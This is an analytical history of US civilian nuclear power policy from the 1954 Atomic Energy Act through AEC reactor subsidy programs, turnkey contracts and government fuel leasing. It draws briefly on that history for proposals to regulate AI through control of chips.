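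The Eisenhower administration wanted to avoid this federal expansion. It planned for the AEC to buy electricity from a new company formed by two private utility groups, under a contract named after the groups' executives Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates. The company would build a conventional power station in Arkansas and supply the TVA's system, replacing power that the TVA was delivering to the AEC. Supporters of public power saw this as an attempt to use the AEC's budget to limit the TVA's growth.

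Because the 1954 bill defined the AEC's powers, opponents of the Dixon-Yates contract could use it to attack the deal. Anderson proposed an amendment that would have let the AEC buy electricity only from suppliers who delivered it directly to AEC installations, which Dixon-Yates could not do. The amendment would also have required the AEC to submit new power contracts to the Joint Committee. TIME's *THE CONGRESS* reported that nobody had expected a major fight over the bill until Anderson made his proposal, which set off "one of the bitterest filibusters ever". The filibuster, an attempt to block a Senate vote by prolonging debate, had gone on for six days before people recognized it as one.

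The Senate rejected Anderson's amendment by 55 votes to 36 on 21 July (Voteview, *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 189*) and passed the bill on 27 July. It had added provisions that the House did not want, so members of both chambers had to negotiate a common text. The Senate rejected that text by 48 votes to 41 on 13 August (Voteview, *Key Vote 83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242*), and the negotiators had to try again. Eisenhower signed the final version on 30 August.

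Democrats won control of Congress in November. They could not stop the AEC from signing the Dixon-Yates contract, but TIME reported that they threatened to nullify it the next year. Lyndon Johnson, their leader in the Senate, expected to give it "a quiet burial". Eisenhower canceled the contract in July 1955, after Memphis decided to build its own power station. By then Anderson was chairman of the Joint Committee, and its Democratic majority wanted the government to do more to speed up reactor development.

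### The compromises in the 1954 Act

The two sides were closer on reactors than the filibuster can make them seem. The Joint Committee agreed unanimously in July 1954 to allow private ownership of reactors and private use of nuclear fuel. Public bodies and cooperatives could apply for the same licenses. The remaining dispute was largely about whether the federal government could also sell nuclear electricity, and who would have first claim on it.

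Supporters of public power wanted to authorize the AEC or another federal agency to build commercial plants, with the Department of the Interior selling the electricity under the preference rules used for dams. The Senate adopted this proposal, known as the Johnson amendment, but the negotiators removed it. The final law allowed the AEC to sell electricity from experimental reactors and from reactors that made nuclear material, but barred it from building plants solely to sell power commercially.

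Marks doubts that this prohibition made much practical difference. Even with the Johnson amendment, a federal agency would have needed money from Congress for each plant, and usually another law as well. A Congress willing to provide both could also have lifted the ban. The private side had won an advantage that a later majority could reverse.

The public side won two preferences. The AEC had to favor public bodies, cooperatives and areas with high power costs when it issued commercial licenses and when it sold electricity from its own reactors. Congress copied the idea from the laws on dams, where it matters who gets the first license because a river has few good sites. The preference mattered less for reactors, because they do not need rare sites and Marks expected enough fuel for both public and private plants. The license preference also had no immediate effect, because the early plants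 were experimental and the AEC treated all applicants for experimental licenses alike.

Public agencies' preference in buying electricity also had little practical value at first. In 1955 they fought for power from an AEC test reactor at West Milton, New York. The reactor's output was small and too unreliable for ordinary customers, and the AEC priced it at three-tenths of a cent per kilowatt-hour, far below its cost. Marks concludes that public and private utilities both wanted the power for prestige. The public agencies also hoped to establish that the government must arrange delivery of the power they had a right to buy.

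Strauss and Eisenhower otherwise favored private enterprise, but on patents they had backed five years of compulsory licensing. Mazuzan and Walker report that House and Senate negotiators argued over this requirement at length before keeping it. The economist Walter Adams still thought the 1954 Act's patent and power provisions would stifle competition, a view Marks considers extreme.

Public bodies had equal access to licenses but less access to money. Most of them sold electricity at cost and built up no reserves for experiments. Private utilities could charge experimental work to their operating expenses and deduct it from their taxes. In 1955 the AEC provisionally rejected a reactor proposal from the Consumers Public Power District of Nebraska because the district had requested too much government aid, but agreed to reconsider that October. The AEC had also begun offering to own the reactors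 at small plants, as part of a wider subsidy program.

Marks judged that the 1954 Act favored private power mainly by preventing an exclusively public nuclear industry. He expected the preferences to help public agencies keep their share of the electricity market but not enlarge it.

### The Gore-Holifield bill

The Democrats next proposed a federal construction program. Gore introduced a bill in 1955 that would have directed the AEC to build six experimental power reactors in different parts of the country. The AEC would have considered each region's need for electricity when choosing the sites, so the plants could have supplied public power as well as tested reactor designs.

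In 1956 Gore and Holifield proposed six government pilot plants, each with a different design, to advance nuclear power generation "at the maximum possible rate". Using different designs made technical sense because nobody yet knew which type of reactor would be best. The bill requested $440 million, according to Atomic Insights' *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy*. That was 1.7 to 2.8 times what Tybout estimates the AEC had spent on civilian reactors by the previous summer.

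Supporters argued that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Opponents denied this and said private industry could develop reactors faster. Strauss said the civilian program was "accomplishing far more than we had reason to expect in 1954". He had some evidence. Walker and Wellock report that by August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, two without government assistance, and that the response rather surprised the AEC. But these plans could not yet show that private companies would build plants quickly or produce cheap electricity.

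Anderson tried to soften the bill to avoid an open fight between public and private power. The Senate passed the revised version in July by nine votes. On 24 July the House debated it for seven hours and accepted several amendments that the administration favored. The bill then failed by twelve votes.

The official AEC history, quoted by Atomic Insights, shows that divisions among Democrats defeated the bill. Twenty-seven House Democrats did not vote, and another twenty-seven sided with the Republicans. The bill would have passed if seven of those who voted against it had supported it. Anderson wrote in his memoirs that coal interests, which saw any nuclear electricity as a threat, had joined the private utilities in opposing it. His account helps explain why some members broke with their party, but he was hardly a neutral witness, and even came to believe that Strauss opposed all nuclear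 power to protect the Rockefeller family's fossil fuel investments.

The narrow defeat of the government plants put pressure on the AEC to show results, and in January 1957 the agency announced another round of assistance for private plants. That August the House approved $30 million for it by 214 votes to 135, according to Voteview's *85th Congress > House > Vote 88*. The margin was much larger than the one that had defeated the government plants.

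### What the British program shows about speed

Britain took the approach Congress had rejected. Its government built the Calder Hall nuclear power station, which Queen Elizabeth II opened in October 1956, less than three months after the House vote. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport, began producing electricity in December 1957. Commonwealth Edison's Dresden station, the first large plant under private ownership, entered commercial service in 1960. The dates support Holifield's claim that a government could build a working plant sooner than private companies would.

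However, the AEC owned the Shippingport reactor. Shippingport and Calder Hall were both government projects, so public ownership cannot explain the gap of about fourteen months between them.

The military purpose of the British program is a more likely explanation. Marks describes British plants that would make plutonium for weapons, with electricity as a by-product. The United States already had separate plutonium reactors and was testing many power reactor designs, while Britain could concentrate on a type of plant that its weapons program needed anyway. The Gore-Holifield bill called for six designs, so its plants might well have taken longer.

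The comparison is even less useful for judging cost. Marks explains that Britain assigned its plutonium an "arbitrarily high value", which allowed it to price the electricity competitively. Private companies could have done the same with a willing buyer for their plutonium, as Monsanto had hoped to in 1950.

By 1963 the American industry was settling on light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the chain reaction. The Navy and Westinghouse had developed this technology for submarines, and the AEC then paid to adapt it for Shippingport. Private utilities eventually bought a design that had come out of a government program in which a private contractor did much of the engineering.

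## Subsidies that drew reluctant utilities into nuclear power

The 1954 Act let utilities own reactors, but most utilities had little reason to want one. In James Erwin's view, civilian nuclear power would have done better in a free market. The years after 1954 offer a partial test of this view, because companies could build reactors with or without federal money, and a few chose to build without it.

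Eisenhower doubted that industry would take part without large subsidies, as Holl, Anders and Buck report in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (1986), a Department of Energy history. In March 1953 his National Security Council decided that the government would have to keep paying for long-term research even if Congress allowed private ownership. The council expected private owners to bear the financial risk of their plants, as in any other industry.

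### Why utilities held back

Walker and Wellock write that nuclear plants were certain to cost much more to build and run than coal or oil plants, and that nobody expected short-term profits. In 1957 a symposium of the American Management Association concluded that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for another decade. Neither the industry nor Strauss's own agency believed his 1954 prediction that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter".

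Utilities also had to choose among designs that nobody had tested at full size. The AEC considered about 80 reactor concepts before selecting five for development in 1954 (Davis, 2014, *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*). A utility that chose badly could be left with an expensive plant of a type nobody else used.

A successful early plant would benefit other utilities as well as its owner. The contracts described in the hearing record *Review of Proposals Under Power Demonstration Program* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1957) required companies to give the AEC their technical and cost data, which the AEC could then share. This was reasonable in return for public money, but it gave each utility a reason to wait for another to build first.

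Industry leaders thought a disastrous accident unlikely but did not rule it out. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that accidents could happen no matter how careful a company was.

The attractions were mostly long-term. Utilities could gain experience with a technology they might need later, while manufacturers hoped to sell reactors abroad.

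### Shippingport

The AEC began with Shippingport, a plant whose reactor the government would own. The plant grew out of an aircraft carrier reactor that the Eisenhower administration had canceled as too expensive. Westinghouse had already started work on that reactor, so the AEC had the company remove the naval features and design a power station. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, took charge of the project.

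Duquesne Light offered to run the plant, buy its steam, provide the site and contribute to the cost of the reactor. The AEC told the Joint Committee that the offer was almost too good to believe. Holl and colleagues put the cost of Shippingport at $55 million, of which Duquesne paid $5 million.

Shippingport was a pressurized-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Davis notes that the AEC ranked this design last of its five designs for long-term economic promise. A Joint Committee report of March 1954 likewise described a "poor long-term prospect for producing low-cost atomic power" but supported the project because no other type was as ready for full-scale construction.

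The 60-megawatt Shippingport plant ran successfully, but its capital cost was about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant, according to Touran (2020), in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*. A utility considering its own reactor would still have been discouraged by the price, even if reassured that the engineering worked.

### The first round, 1955

On 10 January 1955 the AEC announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which was meant to get companies to build, own and run reactors. The AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories and to pay a fixed sum toward research done elsewhere. It would also buy the plutonium and other special nuclear material that the reactors produced.

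The AEC offered to waive its charge for using government-owned fuel for up to seven years, though companies would still pay for the uranium their reactors consumed. They would also have to finance construction and most operating costs. If a project went over budget, the company would pay the difference, as Davis explains in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace III* (2014).

The AEC received four proposals, from groups based in Chicago, Detroit, New England and Nebraska. None strictly followed the AEC's criteria, and two amounted to government projects with industrial participation. Holl and colleagues call the AEC's problem the "Shippingport dilemma". The more help the AEC gave, the more the plants would resemble Shippingport and the less they would be private. If it gave too little, it would lose influence over the technology's development, and companies might not build at all.

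The AEC approved the Chicago and Detroit proposals first and accepted the other two later. The Chicago group, led by Commonwealth Edison, then withdrew from the program and built its Dresden plant without program money. Detroit Edison and its partners went ahead with the Fermi reactor.

According to Touran, Strauss said in 1955 that industry was willing to cover 90 percent of the cost of the program's plants. The contract for the Nebraska plant, at Hallam, left most of the cost to the AEC. Under the terms presented to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1957, the AEC would build the reactor and pay $51.5 million of an estimated $68.1 million, or 76 percent. The Consumers Public Power District would provide the site and generating equipment, contribute $5.2 million toward the reactor and run the plant for five years.

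The AEC also protected the district from high fuel costs. It would supply the first load of fuel free, then charge a price linked to the average cost of fossil fuels and cover any excess itself. The district still had to pay for overruns in routine operation and maintenance, so it had a reason to run the plant efficiently.

### The second round for small utilities

The second round, announced in September 1955, called for small reactors and encouraged public power bodies to apply. The National Security Council had asked for small designs because it thought they might sell better abroad. Negotiations with the applicants ran into so many problems that the AEC had to rewrite its terms. Under the new terms, which Davis compares to those at Shippingport, the AEC would own the reactor and pay for the research and the first load of fuel, and the utility would own the electrical equipment and run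 the whole plant.

The Rural Cooperative Power Association, which planned a plant at Elk River, Minnesota, got even more protection. If the cooperative spent more on the reactor than it would have spent using a conventional boiler of the same size, the AEC would pay the difference. If it spent less, it would pay the difference to the AEC. This arrangement made the experiment affordable for a small utility but left the cooperative little financial reason to keep costs down.

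The AEC expected to pay $10 million of the estimated $12.7 million for Elk River. The cooperative would spend $1.75 million on generating equipment, and the manufacturer, American Machine and Foundry, would contribute $1 million and pay for any overruns on the reactor. The evening before the hearing, the manufacturer told the AEC that it would not proceed without considerably more than the agreed ceiling price, and the AEC had to withdraw the contract from the committee's agenda. Another company, ACF Industries, took over the reactor. Uncertainty about costs evidently troubled reactor manufacturers as well as utilities.

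### The later rounds

In January 1957 the AEC opened a third round on much the same terms as the first. Northern States Power's Pathfinder plant, in South Dakota, shows how differently these terms divided the costs. The company would own the plant and, with contributions from ten other utilities, pay about $22.8 million of the estimated $29.8 million cost. The AEC would pay at most $7 million, of which $6 million was for research and only $1 million for the waiver of fuel-use charges. At Hallam, too, the AEC budgeted far more for research before construction ($18.2 million) than for the waiver ($1.3 million).

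Congress gained more control over these arrangements in 1957. Representative Clarence Cannon, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, claimed the program was illegal because Congress had not specifically authorized its projects. Holl and colleagues think he was wrong on the law, but the AEC accepted a compromise that gave the Joint Committee power to authorize the projects. The AEC then had to submit the basis of each contract to the committee and wait 45 days while Congress was in session, unless the committee waived the delay.

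A modified third round followed in August 1962, for plants of at least 400 megawatts. The AEC again capped its contribution and offered to waive fuel-use charges. It started no new projects under the program after 1964.

The table covers the 15 projects that Holl and colleagues list under the program. Output is in megawatts of electricity, and the start date is when the reactor first sustained a chain reaction. A boiling-water reactor makes steam inside the reactor, and a superheat design uses nuclear heat to raise the steam's temperature further. A breeder produces more fissionable material than it consumes.

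| Round | Plant | Reactor type | Output | Start | Fate by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yankee, Massachusetts | Pressurized water | 175 | August 1960 | Operating |
| First | Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium-cooled, with graphite | 75 | August 1962 | Closed in 1964 |
| First | Fermi, Michigan | Sodium-cooled breeder | 61 | August 1963 | Partial meltdown in 1966; decommissioned in 1972 |
| Second | Elk River, Minnesota | Boiling water | 22 | November 1962 | Closed in 1968 |
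| Second | Piqua, Ohio | Cooled by an organic liquid | 11.4 | June 1963 | Stopped for repairs in 1966; contract ended in 1967 |
| Second | La Crosse, Wisconsin | Boiling water | 50 | July 1967 | Operating |
| Second | BONUS, Puerto Rico | Boiling water with superheat | 16.5 | April 1964 | Decommissioned in 1968 |
| Third | Big Rock Point, Michigan | Boiling water | 72 | September 1962 | Operating |
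| Third | Carolinas-Virginia, South Carolina | Heavy water in pressure tubes | 17 | March 1963 | Closed in 1967 |
| Third | Pathfinder, South Dakota | Boiling water with superheat | 58.5 | March 1964 | Closed in 1967 |
| Third | Peach Bottom 1, Pennsylvania | Gas-cooled | 40 | March 1966 | Closed in 1974 |
| Third | Fort St. Vrain, Colorado | Gas-cooled | 330 | January 1974 | Operating |
| Modified third | San Onofre 1, California | Pressurized water | 450 | June 1967 | Operating |
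| Modified third | Connecticut Yankee, Connecticut | Pressurized water | 575 | July 1967 | Operating |
| Modified third | Malibu, California | Pressurized water | Not built | None | Canceled in 1972 |

### Yankee Rowe

The Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, came closest to what the AEC had hoped for in 1955. Ten New England utilities formed the Yankee Atomic Electric Company in 1954, soon after Congress opened the industry. Together they financed all of the construction, so each risked only part of the money. According to Devanney's *The rise and fall of Yankee Rowe*, the utilities called the plant "experimental" and built it to learn about nuclear power. Kenneth Nichols, a former deputy head of the Manhattan Project, led the work.

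The AEC granted a construction permit in 1957. The reactor started in August 1960 and entered commercial operation in July 1961. Touran reports that the final capital cost was 23 percent below the estimate. The owners had a strong reason to control spending because they had to pay any overrun.

Federal support for Yankee went beyond the research and fuel terms of the first round. Westinghouse designed Yankee's reactor after its government-funded work on submarines and Shippingport. Engineers at Shippingport had found that uranium metal failed quickly in hot water, but uranium oxide, a ceramic, made a surprisingly good fuel. Yankee's first fuel load was uranium oxide in stainless steel tubes, so its owners avoided some of the most expensive trial and error.

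### Dresden and Indian Point

Dresden, near Chicago, and Indian Point, near New York City, were built entirely with private money. Dresden's reactor started in October 1959 and Indian Point's in August 1962. These two plants are the best evidence for Erwin's view because they were large and their owners, Commonwealth Edison's group and Consolidated Edison, went ahead without program money.

Dresden and Indian Point nevertheless used designs that the government had helped to develop. Dresden had a boiling-water reactor, a type that the AEC's Argonne National Laboratory had tested in Idaho. Argonne then built a $6.1 million experimental plant near Chicago, which it finished almost three years before Dresden started. Indian Point had a pressurized-water reactor, like Shippingport and Yankee. Industry also did some research of its own, including at a privately financed boiling-water prototype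 that General Electric and Pacific Gas and Electric opened at Vallecitos, California, in 1957.

The government also indemnified the owners against accident claims, and they had to lease their enriched uranium from the AEC. Indian Point's first fuel load was a mixture of highly enriched uranium and thorium, which its developers hoped would make uranium supplies last longer. The benefits of thorium proved hard to achieve, according to Touran, and the second load was low-enriched uranium oxide without thorium.

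Dresden and Indian Point therefore show that a few large utilities would build reactors without a construction subsidy once the government had paid for much of the early research, but not that the industry would have started without that research. Erwin could reply that nobody can know what companies would have done in a free market, because the 1946 Act had prevented them from developing their own reactors. But companies were free to build from 1954, and most still waited.

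### Results of the program

By 1962 six large nuclear plants were running in the United States, including Shippingport, Dresden and Indian Point. Most were reliable and performed better than expected, often exceeding their rated output. But none could compete on cost with conventional plants. In a report to President John F. Kennedy that November, the AEC admitted that its 1950s programs had left the nuclear industry with too much capital and too little work. It also said that light-water reactors were nearly competitive.

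The demonstration program helped utilities and manufacturers decide which designs to abandon. Eight of the 14 plants that began operating had stopped by the end of 1974, and five of the six still running in 1984 were light-water reactors without superheat. Hallam closed seven months after entering commercial operation. In *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, a RAND Corporation paper, Allen (1976) sees an advantage in trying so many reactor types, because the failure of one project did not disrupt the whole effort.

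The closures are weaker evidence about which designs were best. Most of the alternatives had only one or two small plants in the program, while pressurized-water reactors had benefited from years of naval spending. Allen also criticizes the AEC for mixing experiments with demonstrations. An experiment can succeed by revealing that a design does not work, but a demonstration is supposed to convince buyers that it does. A small utility that had agreed to supply its customers from an untried reactor needed the reactor to work.

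Baer, Johnson and Merrow (1976) found in *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* that large projects with heavy federal funding were especially prone to difficulty. The supporting case studies by Baer, Conover and colleagues (1976) included power reactors. Hallam fits the pattern, but the subsidy may not have caused its trouble, since governments may also pay a larger share when a technology is riskier. Pathfinder also closed, in 1967, though its owners had expected to bear more than three-quarters of the cost.

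The program also produced less commercial experience than its long list of plants suggests. Only two of its light-water plants, Yankee and Big Rock Point, were in commercial operation in December 1963, when a utility first announced that it had chosen a reactor because it would be cheaper than a conventional plant.

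## Turnkey contracts and the rush of reactor orders in the 1960s

That utility was Jersey Central Power and Light, which had chosen a General Electric reactor for its Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. General Electric would build the whole plant for a fixed price, without a subsidy from the AEC. Other utilities were skeptical at first, but in 1966 and 1967 they ordered about fifty reactors.

### Oyster Creek

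Larger plants were expected to cost less per kilowatt than those of the demonstration program, but utilities would not risk financing them, and by 1962 reactor orders had stopped. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, by the economists Montgomery and Quirk (1978), describes how the Joint Committee responded by setting aside $20 million of the AEC's money for commercial-size plants. Westinghouse won contracts for two of them, Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre. Even after the subsidy, each cost its owners about $180 per kilowatt, compared with $110 to $160 for a coal plant.

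Jersey Central's parent company announced Oyster Creek on 12 December 1963 (Gordon 2023, *General Public Utilities Announces Plans for a Commercial Nuclear Reactor*). General Electric had offered a 515-megawatt plant for $66 million, or about $130 per kilowatt. Walker and Wellock report that General Electric underbid Westinghouse and the makers of coal-fired plants. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told President Lyndon Johnson that the contract was an "economic breakthrough".

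Jersey Central expected the Oyster Creek plant to produce electricity over its lifetime for less than 4 mills (0.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour. To match that, a conventional plant would have needed coal at just under $5 a ton. Resources' *Some Highlights of 1964 Energy* put that coal price at least 30 percent below the average paid by utilities in the Middle Atlantic states in 1963. The magazine also warned that the comparison applied only to Oyster Creek, because Jersey Central had unusually low capital charges and General Electric might have bid low.

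General Electric expected to lose money on the plant. In one account that Montgomery and Quirk repeat, its engineers hoped that experience would cut construction costs enough for the company to break even after three plants. Devanney also suggests, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, that a manufacturer could accept a loss on the reactor to win a very profitable contract for its fuel. Westinghouse had to offer similar prices or risk leaving the market to General Electric. In February 1965 Commonwealth Edison chose General Electric for a second reactor at Dresden, according to General Electric's *Nuclear Power Newsletter* (1965).

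### How a turnkey contract shifts risk

In a turnkey contract the manufacturer designs and builds the plant, gets it through licensing and testing, and hands it over ready to run. The usual fixed price covered all of this but not interest during construction, so a delay could still cost the utility money.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a 500-megawatt plant for $65 million, but building it costs $130 million. Under a turnkey contract, the utility pays $65 million and the manufacturer loses the other $65 million. Under an ordinary contract, the utility pays the full $130 million and asks its state regulator for permission to recover the money from its customers.

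An overrun of this size, $130 per kilowatt of capacity, would also erase the plant's cost advantage over coal. If the utility's capital charges are 10 percent a year and the plant runs for the equivalent of 7,000 hours a year at full power, the overrun adds about 1.9 mills to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, raising it from 4 mills to almost 6.

Montgomery and Quirk think utilities were better placed to bear cost overruns because they were regulated monopolies and could raise their rates. They also think turnkey contracts reward the manufacturer for choosing cheap components, even if these make the plant more expensive to run. Devanney argues that a manufacturer that builds many plants is far better placed than a utility to bear the risk, and that the same manufacturers continued to sell coal plants at fixed prices. His argument seems stronger on cost control, since charging customers for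 an overrun doesn't reduce it.

### The manufacturers' losses

Montgomery and Quirk count 13 turnkey plants contracted between December 1962 and mid-1966, seven by General Electric and six by Westinghouse. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Department of Energy, counts 14.

To estimate the losses, Montgomery and Quirk compared the costs utilities reported with estimates from a 1974 AEC cost model. The difference was $608 million for General Electric and $471 million for Westinghouse, or almost $1.1 billion in total. Executives of the two companies had also indicated combined losses of about $1 billion. But Montgomery and Quirk call their plant-by-plant figures "educated guesses" at best, because earlier estimates from the engineering firm behind the model had been inaccurate.

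Oyster Creek shows how uncertain the figures are. The model implies that General Electric lost $79 million on the plant. But Devanney cites a claim by the nuclear critic Daniel Ford that the company spent as much as $90 million. Devanney puts the contract at $60 million, so the loss by Ford's figure would be at most $30 million.

General Electric announced in June 1966 that it would stop selling turnkey plants in the United States, and Westinghouse in practice stopped at about the same time. Despite the timing, Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the companies had discovered the true costs and left utilities to pay them. Westinghouse blamed its overruns largely on labor costs, which had risen by about 5 percent a year before 1967 and rose by about 30 percent a year from then on. The manufacturers had no special information about such trends when they withdrew their offers.

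### Orders before experience

In 1967 Philip Sporn, a former president of the American Electric Power Service Corporation, called the rush of orders the "great bandwagon market". The table combines order figures from Walker and Wellock with cost figures from Montgomery and Quirk. Costs are in dollars per kilowatt, not adjusted for inflation, and include estimates of what the turnkey plants cost their manufacturers.

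| Year of order | Reactors ordered | Nuclear share of all capacity ordered | Average first estimate | Average cost of plants completed by January 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% | $120 | $240 |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% | $125 | $240 |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% | $150 | $365 |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% | $155 | $460 |

Montgomery and Quirk's own count of orders is slightly different: 7, 21, 31 and 16.

Reactor designs also grew from 500 to 800 and then 1,000 megawatts during the late 1960s, while operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Manufacturers called this "design by extrapolation", and it had seemed to work for coal plants since the early 1950s.

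Oyster Creek came online on 1 December 1969, according to EIA's *America's oldest operating nuclear power plant to retire on Monday* (2018). By then the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, more than 130 times that of Oyster Creek, before the first full-scale light-water plants began operating.

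Most of the utilities that joined the rush did not have a fixed price. Only six of the 1966 orders were turnkey contracts, but utilities seem to have based their estimates for the other plants on turnkey prices. In 1967, General Electric admitted in its annual report that earlier commitments made to win customers were still hurting its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association pointed out that coal must therefore be more competitive than turnkey prices implied.

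Utilities had other reasons to buy reactors. They worried about air pollution from coal, and a reactor protected them against rising coal prices. New connections between utilities made it easier to sell surplus electricity from a large plant. Regulators also let utilities earn a return on the capital they invested, so an expensive plant with cheap fuel could increase their permitted profits.

In their book *Light Water*, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian describe how government officials and the nuclear industry persuaded each other. Officials cited the industry's cost claims as proof that federal research had succeeded, and the industry cited the officials' statements as confirmation. Seaborg's praise for Oyster Creek fits this account, since the "breakthrough" was a price at which the manufacturer expected to lose money. A 1979 review of the book in The Texas Observer suggested that Bupp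 and Derian hoped to revive public support for nuclear power by debunking its mythology.

### The strain on the AEC

The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, so each staff member had nearly five times as much work. Reviewing a construction permit application took about a year on average in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

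The applications were also harder to judge. Utilities wanted to build closer to cities, and the AEC informally refused urban sites but was more open to suburban ones. Public safety therefore depended less on distance and more on equipment inside the plant. Larger reactors produced more heat after shutdown, which led to disputes over whether their emergency cooling would work. Results from small reactors could not settle these disputes, and the AEC was approving large reactors faster than utilities could finish and run them.

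### Cost growth and cancellations

In January 1967, utilities that had ordered reactors in 1966 without turnkey contracts expected them to cost an average of $122 per kilowatt. By April 1976, the estimate for those still under construction was $429. Inflation explains only part of the increase, because general prices rose by 69 percent between 1967 and 1976, and construction prices by 88 percent.

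Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the increase before 1970 to bottlenecks. Manufacturers delivered pressure vessels late, builders had labor trouble, and the AEC could not keep up with applications. For the increase after 1970, they give more weight to new safety and environmental requirements, many of which followed challenges by opponents of the plants.

In an earlier study, Bupp had blamed the opponents for most of the cost growth. Montgomery and Quirk found that reviews had also slowed where nobody objected. Uncontested construction permits took an average of 8.7 months for applications filed in 1966 and 28.3 months for those filed in 1970. The 1970 figure covers only three applications, but the delays at the AEC support their view that opponents were not the only cause.

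Inexperience probably raised costs too. Gillespie and colleagues found that about half the utilities that invested in reactors bought only one, so they could not apply what they had learned to another. Building larger reactors also did not produce the expected savings. A government analysis found that larger reactors would have been cheaper per kilowatt if they had taken no longer to build, but they took so much longer that they cost more.

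Orders peaked again in 1972 and 1973, when utilities ordered 75 reactors, and then the market collapsed. In 1975 and 1976 utilities ordered seven reactors and canceled sixteen. Higher energy prices and a recession had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, and many utilities had trouble financing new plants. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 therefore did not start the collapse. By 1984 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was describing nuclear power as "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

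The plants that utilities did finish could still be good investments. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* reports a survey in which 24 utilities estimated that nuclear power had saved their customers more than $750 million in 1974 compared with fossil fuels. The utilities were defending their own decisions, and fuel prices had just soared. But Montgomery and Quirk also think that utilities which chose reactors in the late 1960s may have been right in hindsight, because coal became more expensive too.

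### Did the United States choose the wrong reactor?

Almost all of these orders were for light-water reactors. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argues that this type came to dominate largely because the Navy had adopted and developed it early for submarines. His argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves with use. Each plant gives engineers experience that makes the next one cheaper or more reliable. A technology with an early lead can therefore dominate the market even if a rival would have been better after the same amount of investment, an outcome economists call lock-in.

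Di Nucci, in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, also links the early success of light-water reactors to military research and close ties between government and industry. The Navy had less influence on General Electric's boiling-water reactors, which drew more on the AEC's research at Argonne.

The main reply is that the AEC did try the alternatives. Gillespie and colleagues write that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants. *Abridged History Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* similarly describes the early programs as a way to eliminate designs that were too difficult, less safe or uneconomic.

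These tests answer only part of Cowan's argument, because light water already had a head start. Its better results could reflect that head start, a better design or both. Cowan has a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a rival reactor would have performed with the same support. There is good evidence that government spending gave light water its lead, but much weaker evidence that the United States passed over a better reactor.

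### Discipline or excess

Competition brought some discipline to the manufacturers. General Electric and Westinghouse risked their own money to show that large reactors would work, and they bore the loss when their prices proved too low. Montgomery and Quirk describe the turnkey plants as privately financed demonstration projects. These plants are better evidence for James Erwin's faith in private enterprise than the subsidized plants of the 1950s, although the turnkey reactors still depended on earlier federal research.

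Cost discipline weakened once utilities took over the risk of overruns, because their customers could not easily switch to another supplier and regulators often let them recover higher costs. Competition between manufacturers did not correct the mistaken estimates, because utilities placed most of their orders before they knew what the first commercial plants would cost to build and run. The rush of orders after mid-1966 was therefore largely excessive, even if some of the plants later paid off. It ended when utilities ran short of money and demand for electricity slowed, several years after the first large overruns became apparent.

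## Government ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964

The government gave up ownership of nuclear fuel as utilities took over the financial risk of building reactors. From 1954 to 1964, a company could own a reactor but had to lease its enriched uranium from the AEC. Belfield and others who want to regulate AI through its chips assume that a government can control a technology by controlling a scarce input. The AEC had such an input in enriched uranium, and its experience helps show how much of its power came from owning the fuel.

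Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Light-water reactors need fuel with 2 to 4 percent. In the United States, only the government had plants that could enrich uranium to that level, and it had built them for weapons.

### How the leases worked

Congress used ownership as one justification for regulation. In the findings of the 1954 Act, it declared that the government must regulate other people's use of "the property of the United States". It also gave reasons that did not depend on ownership, including interstate commerce, national security and public health.

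Until 1967 the President had to decide each year how much special nuclear material the AEC would produce and how much it could distribute, according to the statutory notes on CounselStack. In February 1956 Eisenhower approved 40,000 kilograms for reactors at home and abroad. The AEC, in its *12th report*, called this the period's most important step toward peaceful uses of atomic energy.

A lease between the AEC and Japan, reproduced in The World and Japan Database's *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (1970), shows how the payments worked, though an American utility's terms may have differed in detail. The AEC opened an account for the customer and recorded the value of the fuel it delivered at its own published prices. The customer paid an annual use charge on the daily balance. It also paid for any fuel it consumed or lost, even if the loss was not its fault, and these payments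 reduced the balance.

A lease published in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1965), set the use charge at 4 percent of the fuel's value a year. Suppose a 200-megawatt reactor starts the year with fuel worth $10 million, and after six months the utility pays for $1 million of uranium that the reactor has consumed. The use charge for the year is $380,000, with $200,000 for the first half and $180,000 for the second. If the plant runs for the equivalent of 7,000 hours at full power, the charge adds about 0.27 mills to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, and the consumed uranium adds another 0.7 mills.

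Government ownership worked partly as a low-interest loan to utilities. In this illustrative example, a utility that bought the same fuel with money that cost 10 percent a year would have paid $950,000 in financing costs instead of $380,000. The AEC also waived the use charge for some early plants.

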